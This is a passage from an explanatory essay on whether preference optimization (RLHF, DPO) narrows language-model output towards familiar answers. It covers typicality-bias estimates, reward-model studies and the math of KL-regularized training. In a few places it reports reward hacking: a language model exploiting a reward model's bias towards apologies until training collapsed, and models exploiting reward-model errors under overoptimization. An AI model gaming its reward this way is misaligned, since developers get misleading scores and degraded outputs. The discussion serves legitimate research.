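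However, *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"* (Hacamo, 2025) summarises a study by Fitzgerald and Ray of a venture capital accelerator, in which consensus rules were on average better at detecting higher-quality startups. The findings are compatible, since a rule that is good at finding solid companies may still miss the rare one that becomes huge.

Generalizing from startups to stories is also questionable, because Gius's explanation relies on competition. If everyone can see that an idea is good, rivals copy it and the advantage disappears. But a joke doesn't become less funny because everyone in the room likes it. The startup evidence does show that an average score can discard useful information, but we can't use it to estimate how often a divisive story is good.

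### Selection before release and after it

Cultural markets can produce unexpected hits because producers release many works and let the public choose. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, an investor estimates a song's revenue, with some error, and releases the song if the estimate exceeds its cost. When costs fall, investors also release songs with weaker forecasts. Some of these songs become hits because the forecasts are imperfect; if forecasts were perfect, all the extra songs would be less appealing than the ones already on sale.

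This happened on a large scale when digital technology cut the cost of making and distributing music. The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008, and artists who would once have looked unpromising, including new artists and those on independent labels, took a growing share of the best-sellers. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the tripling benefited consumers nearly 20 times as much as it would have if forecasts had been perfect. They present their model as an illustration, and the figure depends heavily on how predictable success is, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figure.

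Preference optimization makes a model write low-scoring kinds of stories less often, so readers have fewer chances to prove the scores wrong. Those stories are also scarce when developers later collect ratings on the model's own answers. The same reward model scores every draft the model produces in training. Record labels and publishers also reject work before the public sees it, but work that one rejects can go to another, as Harry Potter did after eight rejections.

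In many cases, unusual kinds of answers would remain available after training, because the KL penalty discourages eliminating them completely and a user can still ask for something strange. Generating many answers and choosing among them would also restore selection after the fact, as long as some of those answers are still unusual.

### The argument from taste

Some critics reach a similar conclusion from the writing itself. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, builds on another blogger's analysis of fiction by DeepSeek-R1. The stories are full of flashy images, such as laughter that "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". Alexander argues that such images impress raters who have little training and are easy for a model to produce, so it learns to use them constantly. Each trick can work well in moderation, but readers tire of it with repetition.

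A single comparison can't measure how often a model repeats itself across outputs. A labeler who sees one striking image in a story doesn't know that the model will put a similar one in every story. Similarly, someone may choose the brighter and more detailed of two pictures without wanting every picture to look like that. Training can then create a feedback loop in which a style that scores well becomes more common in the model's outputs and so gets reinforced more often.

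These are plausible arguments about a mechanism, but they aren't evidence that it operates. Alexander says only that the models were "likely" trained with RLHF, and the essay doesn't compare them with versions trained without it. The examples also complicate the claim that labelers like the familiar. Labelers may choose an image like the pooled laughter because it seems fresh on first reading, and it becomes a cliché only because the model repeats it.

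### When the average is the right target

Most people who ask a model for something want one reliably good answer. In the invented example, a reader who takes a single unusual story has a 31% chance of getting one that scores below 4, while a familiar story almost never scores that low. Ranking by average score suits this reader.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, draw the same distinction between innovation and manufacturing. A company looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 that are merely good, while a factory wants 100 good units. A request for a polite email is closer to the factory's problem, while a search for a novel's plot is closer to the product company's. But twenty unusual stories are worth much less to someone who can't pick out the best one, and in their experiment,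 groups were poor at judging the quality of their own ideas whether or not members had first worked alone.

Reward models may also make mistakes in favour of strange answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept exploiting this until training collapsed. If a reward model's errors are largest for unfamiliar answers, some bad ones will get very high scores, and training will make answers like them more common. The result could be odd, repetitive writing like the "galactic" stories. We therefore can't predict from theory alone which kind of answer a reward model's mistakes will favour, and researchers have to compare its scores for familiar and unusual answers of equal quality.

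## Testing whether the approval signal favours the familiar

A fair test of typicality bias needs pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how typical they are. In their ICML 2026 paper on Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method for getting more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues built such pairs from existing human ratings and concluded that raters favour typical text. Their estimate is the main direct evidence for the bias in human raters.

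### Estimating the bias from human ratings

Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt into three parts:

$$r(y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r_{\text{true}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that a base model would produce it for that prompt, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A base model has learned to predict a huge amount of text, so the log of that probability (the log-likelihood) serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight $\alpha$ is the typicality bias. It is zero if raters ignore typicality, and when it is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

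To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed separate measures of usefulness and approval. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness, and treated correctness as true usefulness and helpfulness as the reward. The test had three steps:

1. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, so that $r_{\text{true}}$ cancels out.
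2. They calculated each answer's log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base.
3. They fitted $\alpha$ to these values and the helpfulness ratings.

The fitted $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with Llama and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with GLM. Both values are very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-14}$).

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of this effect's size. Suppose the mugging joke has an average log-likelihood of −2.0 per token and the cold brew joke −2.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, typicality raises the mugging joke's score by 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.29, relative to the cold brew joke's. If the two jokes were otherwise equally good, labelers would pick the mugging joke about 57% of the time. This lean is modest, but preference optimization can sharpen it by an amount that depends on the size of $\alpha$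 relative to the strength of the KL penalty. The fitted values can't be used directly to calculate that amount, because the reward formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer and the fit used values per token.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for typicality bias in other preference datasets and describe it as pervasive in human preference data. They had expected it because of findings in psychology. People tend to like what they have met often (the mere-exposure effect), and things that come to mind easily seem more likely to them (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written, and people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe. These findings make typicality bias plausible, but they don't measure how large it is among people who compare chatbot answers.

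### Is it familiarity or clarity?

Two equally correct answers can differ greatly in clarity, organisation or completeness, and raters who score overall helpfulness should reward those qualities. If clear writing is also more predictable, the fitted effect of typicality will include some of the effect of clarity.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters don't care about typicality. Suppose also that each extra point of clarity adds 0.8 to the reward, and that each extra unit of log-likelihood per token comes with 0.7 more points of clarity. A simple regression that leaves out clarity would give an $\alpha$ of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, almost exactly the published figure. Matching on correctness doesn't prevent this error. It also does little for jokes and stories, which can't be correct or incorrect in the way a factual answer can.

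Some evidence suggests that likelihood measures fluency more than familiarity. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) and is higher for less predictable text. The paper found that perplexity couldn't distinguish examples that people regard as creative from those they regard as uncreative. Film plots written by people had an average perplexity of 7.0, and plots written by language models, which counted as the uncreative set, had 7.4. Unconventional solutions to practical problems averaged 14.0 and conventional ones 14.1. Scores varied far more within each group than between the group averages.

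Saakyan and colleagues found a closer link at the level of single phrases. Expert writers were more likely to call a phrase creative if it was rarer in a model's training text. But rarer phrases were also less likely to make sense in context in passages by two open models, though not in fiction from the *New Yorker*. In a smaller follow-up with newer models, one of the rare phrases that didn't make sense in context came from GPT-5, which had a character say blessings in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Labelers mostly compare answers written by models, so some who pick the more typical answer may simply be avoiding a mistake.

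Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove this problem by producing pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. They used a single 7-billion-parameter model and tried three methods:

- They asked the model for a response with a probability below 10%. The resulting stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones.
- They raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 1.0 to 1.3. This made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged the writing. In a blind reading of four pairs, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the others scored 2, 3, 4 and 4.
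- They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The gap was smaller, and in the four widest pairs, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2.

The two researchers read the stories blind themselves. They judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs, and more creative in six. Eight pairs are too few to measure anyone's taste, but the result shows how hard it is to get unusual stories of equal quality from a small model. A preference dataset built from such a model's answers will have the same problem.

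Even if clarity explained all of $\alpha$, training on these ratings would still push a model towards more predictable text. Losing the less predictable text would be easier to accept, because much of it would be confusing. Asking raters to score clarity separately would help, but if familiar text feels easier to process, they may rate it as clearer for that reason alone.

### What people choose when someone measures novelty

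Saakyan and colleagues tested whether people prefer the passage with more novel expressions. They had GPT-5 mark the novel expressions in each passage, adjusted the counts for length, and checked whether the difference in adjusted counts predicted people's choices.

In the first dataset, three expert writers compared imitations of famous authors, some by graduates of creative writing programmes and some by language models. The experts tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions (odds ratio 1.88, where 1 would mean no relationship). The second dataset came from LMArena, a website where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. In a sample of 450 comparisons, voters also tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions, but the relationship was weaker (odds ratio 1.24) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Voters also tended to reject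 passages in which GPT-5 had marked more expressions as not fitting the context.

So neither group showed a general preference for the less novel text. This is limited evidence, because the experts always chose between a person's writing and a model's, and novelty may have been correlated with other things that made the person's version better. GPT-5 also detects novelty imperfectly. Its agreement with the experts on which expressions were novel scored about 41, where random guessing scores 10 and a perfect match scores 100. The passages also weren't matched for quality, so both groups could have a small bias toward typical text that was outweighed by other things readers liked.

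Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people to directly rate the novelty of 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, after removing all signs of who had written them. The human stories averaged 3.03 out of 5 for novelty and the AI stories 3.18, a difference well within chance. Ratings for originality, surprise and overall creativity were also about the same.

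People who read these stories one at a time evidently didn't find the AI ones stale. But the human authors were forum users, so the result is weak evidence about how AI stories compare with professional fiction.

Tutone and colleagues also compared the human ratings with each story's perplexity. People rated more predictable stories slightly higher on almost every scale. Even the strongest correlation, between perplexity and ratings of how effective the story was, was weak (−0.23). This result is in the same direction as Zhang and colleagues' and has the same two explanations.

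### Do model judges have a taste for the predictable?

Tutone and colleagues gave the same 200 stories to a model judge, a large open-source language model. It rated the AI stories 4.90 for novelty, compared with 4.20 for the human stories, and gave every AI story a perfect 5 for originality. The judge also tended to score stories as more novel and original when it could predict them more easily, although novel and original writing should be harder to predict. Earlier work by Wataoka and others, which Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, also found that model judges score predictable text more generously than people do.

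Both findings concern finished models, so they can't show whether post-training caused the judges' preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested that in September 2026 by following two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. OLMo-2 has a further stage with verifiable rewards. At every stage, the model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made".

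Each family's base model scored the other family's stories for predictability. The score is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower score means a more predictable story. After post-training, OLMo-2's stories scored 7% to 9% lower than its base model's, and Zephyr's scored 24% to 25% lower than its base model's.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed each judge two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results. Then, holding length fixed, they estimated how a judge's probability of picking a story changed with the story's surprise. In the table, a negative slope means the judge favoured more predictable stories.

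| Model | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Slope when asked which is "better" | Prefers story to scrambled copy, "better" | Prefers story to scrambled copy, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
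| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Post-training barely moves the slopes towards predictable stories. OLMo-2's final judge leans that way slightly more than its base model does, and Zephyr's DPO judge leans the other way. On an average pair, no trained judge's preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. Allowing for uncertainty, the growth could be up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps. Only one slope in the "better" column is clearly different from zero, and it belongs to OLMo-2's base model, so that judge's preference for predictable stories was present before any post-training.

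The last two columns break down the scrambled-story check by training stage. Both base models passed it when asked which text was "more creative", so the trained judges' failure on that question came from post-training. Most of them defaulted to "A" whichever story came first. Training also made the judges favour longer stories more on this question. For a developer who uses a small model to rate creativity, these faults are a more immediate problem than a hidden bias towards the familiar.

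The study is small, with two families of 7-billion-parameter models and ten prompts. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages. Later-stage stories are more predictable, so the comparisons can't show whether a judge preferred them for their predictability or their polish. A length limit cut some stories off mid-sentence.

These results count against the idea that a model which learns to write predictably must also learn to reward predictable writing. They don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who studied human raters. They also don't rule out the bias that Tutone and colleagues found, since that study's judge was larger and compared AI stories with human ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't test any reward models fitted to human choices, which could still pick up typicality bias from their labelers.

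### Reward models and unusual requests

The clearest case of reward models marking down unconventional work comes from images. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary image captions and had a model rewrite them to include qualities that people usually dislike, such as gloomy lighting, clashing elements or blur. Image generators then produced a picture from each original caption and each rewritten one. The researchers gave reward models each rewritten caption with both pictures. A good reward model should give the picture that matches the rewritten caption a higher score, even if the other one is prettier.

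HPSv3, a recent reward model trained on human preferences, chose the matching picture only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its predecessor, HPSv2.1, chose it 56.5% of the time. BLIP-L, a model trained to match images with text rather than on preferences, was right 96.5% of the time, so the requests were not too hard to understand. Some of the reward models had started out as BLIP or a similar model, CLIP, so preference training seems to have made them worse at this task.

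The damage varied a lot between models. PickScore, another preference-trained model, still chose correctly 85.1% of the time, so reward models can evidently learn from people's preferences without losing their ability to recognise an odd request. Guo and colleagues also tested about 10,000 real artworks, which scored much lower than AI-generated images. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI images typically get 10 to 15. HPSv3 was trained mainly on photographs and AI pictures, so its unfamiliarity with paintings explains part of the gap.

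Two limitations call for caution in applying these results to text. A language model picked the test's correct answers, although its choices agreed well with people's. Some of the requests were also for technically bad pictures, which are not the same as novel ones. Still, a reward model that scores the conventional picture higher after an explicit request for the opposite is unlikely to reward an unconventional picture that nobody requested.

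*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models for text adjust to different tastes. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question in different styles, and four versions of the prompt, each written so that one answer fits best. In one item, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

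Given one fitting and one unfitting answer, the best of 24 reward models picked the fitting one 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models chose from all four answers, the highest score was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. A different and much larger model got that score. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the larger model kept the same ranking across all three wordings only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model on pairs.

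Reward models therefore often miss a preference stated in the prompt. But the styles in RMGAP vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, not novelty, so the answers the models wrongly prefer aren't necessarily more familiar. Language models also wrote all the prompts and answers, so real users' preferences might be easier or harder to follow.

Research proposals are a harder case because even experts struggle to agree on them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. On first reading, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only high-confidence judgments. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals with a large gap in scores, on which the team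 estimates 77% human agreement.

The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

TASTE measures agreement about quality, so a low score isn't evidence of a preference for the familiar. But Baig and colleagues found one error that may be relevant. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. A judge that makes this error would tend to mark down a proposal that develops the question in an unexpected direction.

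The low initial agreement matters for preference data in general because, when raters have no firm preference, a slight pull towards the familiar, or towards whichever answer comes first, can decide their choice. One reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

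### Checking a preference dataset

Researchers can check whether a preference dataset favours the familiar by repeating Zhang and colleagues' test with better controls. The first step is to separate the prompts by type, because a lean towards typical answers is harmless in questions about tax law but may be a problem in requests for stories, and an average over the whole dataset would hide the difference.

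The next step is to have a second group of people, who haven't seen the original choices, rate the open-ended answers for clarity, coherence and fit to the prompt. Pairs in which one answer is broken should go. The remaining choices can then be fitted with an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha\,\Delta t + b\,\Delta q + c\,\Delta l)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the difference in typicality between A and B, $\Delta q$ the difference in rated quality and $\Delta l$ the difference in length. Without the last two terms, $\alpha$ absorbs whatever clarity and length contribute.

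Typicality scores depend on whether the base model is given the prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that very short texts look unpredictable without it, because the model has no context for predicting them. One model's single-word answer, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens only. It also helps to use base models from families that didn't write the answers, since models assign higher probability to their own writing. Because likelihood is a doubtful measure of familiarity, people should rate how familiar the answers seem in at least a sample of the pairs.

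Detecting a small bias takes a lot of data. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it takes about 400 independent pairs to distinguish a 57% preference for the typical answer from an even split, and about 4,900 to distinguish a 52% preference.

If a model judge made the choices, it needs testing too. A developer can swap the order of the answers, pair good answers with scrambled copies, and see whether the judge still chooses sensibly under the exact wording used to build the dataset. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark and code released by the research institute Ai2 for testing whether model judges can recognise novelty in research ideas.

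The evidence for typicality bias would be convincing if $\alpha$ stayed clearly above zero on open-ended prompts after controlling for quality and length, across several base models, and when people's familiarity ratings replaced likelihood. If $\alpha$ drops to about zero once clarity is added to the formula, the raters wanted clear writing. A negative $\alpha$ would mean that they favoured the unusual. The same fit should then be run on the reward model's scores for the same pairs, because training uses those scores rather than the raters' choices, and a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in its labelers or miss a strong one.

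## Working out what the training objective does to variety

A model can still give unfamiliar answers after training with a reward model that scores familiar ones slightly higher. How often it does so depends on how training turns differences in score into differences in probability. For RLHF and DPO, simple algebra gives the exact result for a model that fully solves the training objective. Real models fall short of that solution, but it shows how much outputs would narrow even if training worked perfectly.

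### The perfect solution

In RLHF, the reward for an answer $y$ is its score $r(y)$ minus the KL penalty. The net reward is therefore

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives this answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model does. As an answer becomes more probable, its penalty grows and its net reward falls. If one answer has a higher net reward than another, the model can do better by moving a little probability to it. This stops helping only when every answer has the same net reward. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

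$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this solution is the only one. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. DPO has the same target, because Rafailov and colleagues built its loss from this formula.

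$Z$ cancels out in a comparison of two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The ratio of two answers' probabilities after training is their starting ratio multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap in their scores. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this ratio to work out when more than one good answer survives training.

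### How two answers compete

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, only their scores matter, and a small gap between the scores has an enormous effect. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The higher-scoring answer then becomes $e^{100}$ times as probable as the other, a factor of more than $10^{43}$.

The same formula applies to the two coffee jokes, where the labelers' 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Suppose these are the only two jokes available and the reference model tells them equally often. With beta at 1, the trained model tells the mugging joke 60% of the time, matching the share of labelers who preferred it. With beta at 0.1 it tells that joke 98% of the time, and with beta at 0.01 it almost never tells the cold brew joke. With no penalty, only the highest-scoring answer remains.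 Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible answer.

If two answers have equal scores, the factor is $e^0 = 1$ and their starting ratio stays the same, whatever the value of beta. A rare good answer can still become more common as bad answers lose probability, but equally good common answers become more common in the same proportion. In Dymetman's toy example, three correct answers start with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and wrong answers share the other 50%. As beta approaches zero, the wrong answers' probability approaches zero and the correct answers approach 20%, 44% and 36%, which keeps their original proportions.

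GX-Chen and colleagues also count this case as a cause of collapse, because the solution is lopsided whenever the reference model was. That describes the result fairly, but the imbalance comes from earlier training, and preference optimization just doesn't correct it.

When both the scores and the starting probabilities differ, beta decides which answer wins. A rarer answer B overtakes a more common answer A if

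$$r_B - r_A > \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer scored 0.75 and started out about 6.7 times as likely as a rarer one that scored 1.0. By the formula, the rarer answer should become the more likely one when beta falls below about 0.13. This happened when they lowered beta from 0.15 to 0.10.

A weak penalty therefore reduces variety but not necessarily novelty, because an unusual answer can displace a familiar one if the reward model scores it even slightly higher. The objective favours familiar answers only through the penalty, which discourages departures from the reference model, and through any preference for the familiar in the reward model's scores.

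### Typicality bias as a power

Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens when the scores do contain such a preference. In their formula, the reward is an answer's true usefulness plus $\alpha$ times the log of its probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the perfect solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

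The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so among them the trained model's probabilities are the reference model's raised to a power greater than 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, making common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose the reference model produces three equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In the table, $\alpha$ stays at 0.57 and only $\beta$ changes.

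| | Common joke | Less common joke | Rare joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Beta 1 (power 1.57) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Beta 0.5 (power 2.14) | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Beta 0.1 (power 6.7) | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Without typicality bias, every row would be 60, 30 and 10. In the last row, raising the probabilities to the power 6.7 reduces the rare joke's chance to less than 1 in 100,000, even though the joke is as good as the others.

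The published estimate of 0.57 applies per token, not to whole answers, so the last row is not a forecast for any real model. If each joke is 20 tokens long, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.57/20, or about 0.03, for the whole joke. With beta at 0.1, the power is then 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the three jokes end up at about 66%, 27% and 7%, which is a mild narrowing instead of a near-total one.

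The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both beta and every reward score gives the same solution, so a beta of 0.1 can be weak for one reward model and strong for another. The published $\alpha$ comes from people's helpfulness ratings, which may be on a different scale from a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality with base models, whereas the reference model in RLHF is normally an SFT model, whose probabilities may already be narrower. To predict the sharpening in a real training run, a developer would have to fit $\alpha$ to that run's reward scores, using whole-answer log-likelihoods from its reference model.

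Typicality bias also raises the advantage in usefulness that a rarer answer needs to overtake a more common one. Without the bias, the advantage has to exceed $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities. With the bias, it has to exceed $(\alpha + \beta)$ times that log. For the 60% joke and the 10% joke, the log is 1.79. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.57, the rare joke needs an advantage of 0.18 without the bias and 1.2 with it, in the formula's units. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty and can bring the first threshold close to zero, but the second can't fall below 1.02 because the bias in the scores remains.

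### When people want different things

Preference optimization can also reduce variety because people disagree and the reward model has to combine their choices into one score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse, where the trained model practically ignores what a minority of people prefer. Without a penalty, even a 51–49 split among labelers is enough to cause it.

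The KL penalty prevents this extreme but introduces another distortion. Xiao and colleagues show that even a perfectly optimized model matches the labelers' split only if beta is 1 and the reference model gives the two answers equally often. Suppose labelers split evenly between suggesting coffee and suggesting tea, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. The reward model correctly gives the two suggestions equal scores, so the trained model still suggests coffee 90% of the time. Improving the reward model wouldn't change this.

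Xiao and colleagues then generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often assigned one answer nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every extra token. They also compared exact wordings. A suggestion to drink tea can be likely overall even if each of the hundreds of ways to word it is improbable, so the imbalance between two wordings overstates the imbalance between two opinions.

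Matching the labelers' split isn't always a sensible aim either. If 20% of labelers prefer a wrong answer to a tax question, nobody benefits from a model that gives it 20% of the time. Matching makes the most sense where labelers disagree because their tastes or circumstances differ.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of the people giving feedback prefer an answer without the grant and 20% prefer one with it. The score gap is $\ln(80/20)$, or 1.39. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the ratio of answers without the grant to answers with it becomes $4^{10}$, so the chatbot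 mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover people's average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A comparison counts the same however much is at stake, so developers would need another kind of information, such as ratings of how much an answer matters to each person.

A reward model fitted to comparisons follows the Borda count, a voting rule that can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose three equally large groups each love a different odd joke and don't care for the other two, while everyone finds the mugging joke fairly funny. The mugging joke then beats each odd joke in two comparisons out of three, so the best-fitting scores put it $\ln 2$, or 0.69, above each of them. If the reference model tells the four jokes equally often and beta is 0.1, the trained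 model tells the mugging joke 99.7% of the time. The familiar joke wins even though no labeler prefers jokes for being typical, because people who like unusual things often like different ones.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. A single reward model fitted to several groups learns a weighted average of their preferences. Its error for any one group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences diverge from the other groups'.

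The test used GPT-4 to play two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by the group that would later be the minority. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority stayed at about 72% in the unequal cases.

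In a smaller experiment with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. After RLHF, the model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. A review can be both positive and short, and a modified training method satisfied both preferences.

These experiments used artificial groups, and the minority's tastes were unrelated to novelty. Averaging suppresses whatever the minority wants, so it would suppress familiar answers if most labelers preferred unusual ones. The joke example gives a reason to expect familiar answers to win more often, but none of these studies measured how often people's tastes follow that pattern.

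### Errors in the reward model pull the other way

The discussion so far has assumed that scores accurately summarize what labelers chose, but a real reward model makes mistakes, and strong optimization tends to exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

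The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more data reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

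DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't stop the decline in quality.

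As with the "galactic" stories, over-optimization can reduce variety without making answers more familiar. If the approval predictor mistakenly gives a strange answer the highest score, a model that perfectly optimizes the objective will concentrate on that answer, just as it would on a familiar one.

The KL penalty counters this by keeping the model close to familiar text, but it applies equally to strange answers that exploit an error and unusual answers that are good. With beta at 0.1, raising an answer's probability from one in three to one in two lowers the reward by 0.04 points each time the model gives that answer, while raising it from one in 1,000 to one in two lowers the reward by 0.62 points.

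Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, models trained with a penalty scored no higher on the large reward model than models trained without one. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far a model can usefully move depends on how much preference data its developers have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which answers vary in quality along a bell curve. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

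$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, increasing it further brings no benefit and risks exploiting errors. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests that used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, which raises the possible improvement by about 41%. The logarithm also limits how rare an answer developers can safely promote. A thousand comparisons support a divergence of about 6.9, which corresponds to making answers about 1,000 times as probable as before. That is too little data to safely promote an excellent kind of joke that the reference model tells once in a million tries. These figures are rough, because the theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the others', while a real reward model can learn from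 one joke about similar ones. Still, the limit gives developers a reason, unrelated to labelers' tastes, to stay close to familiar text.

### What imperfect training adds

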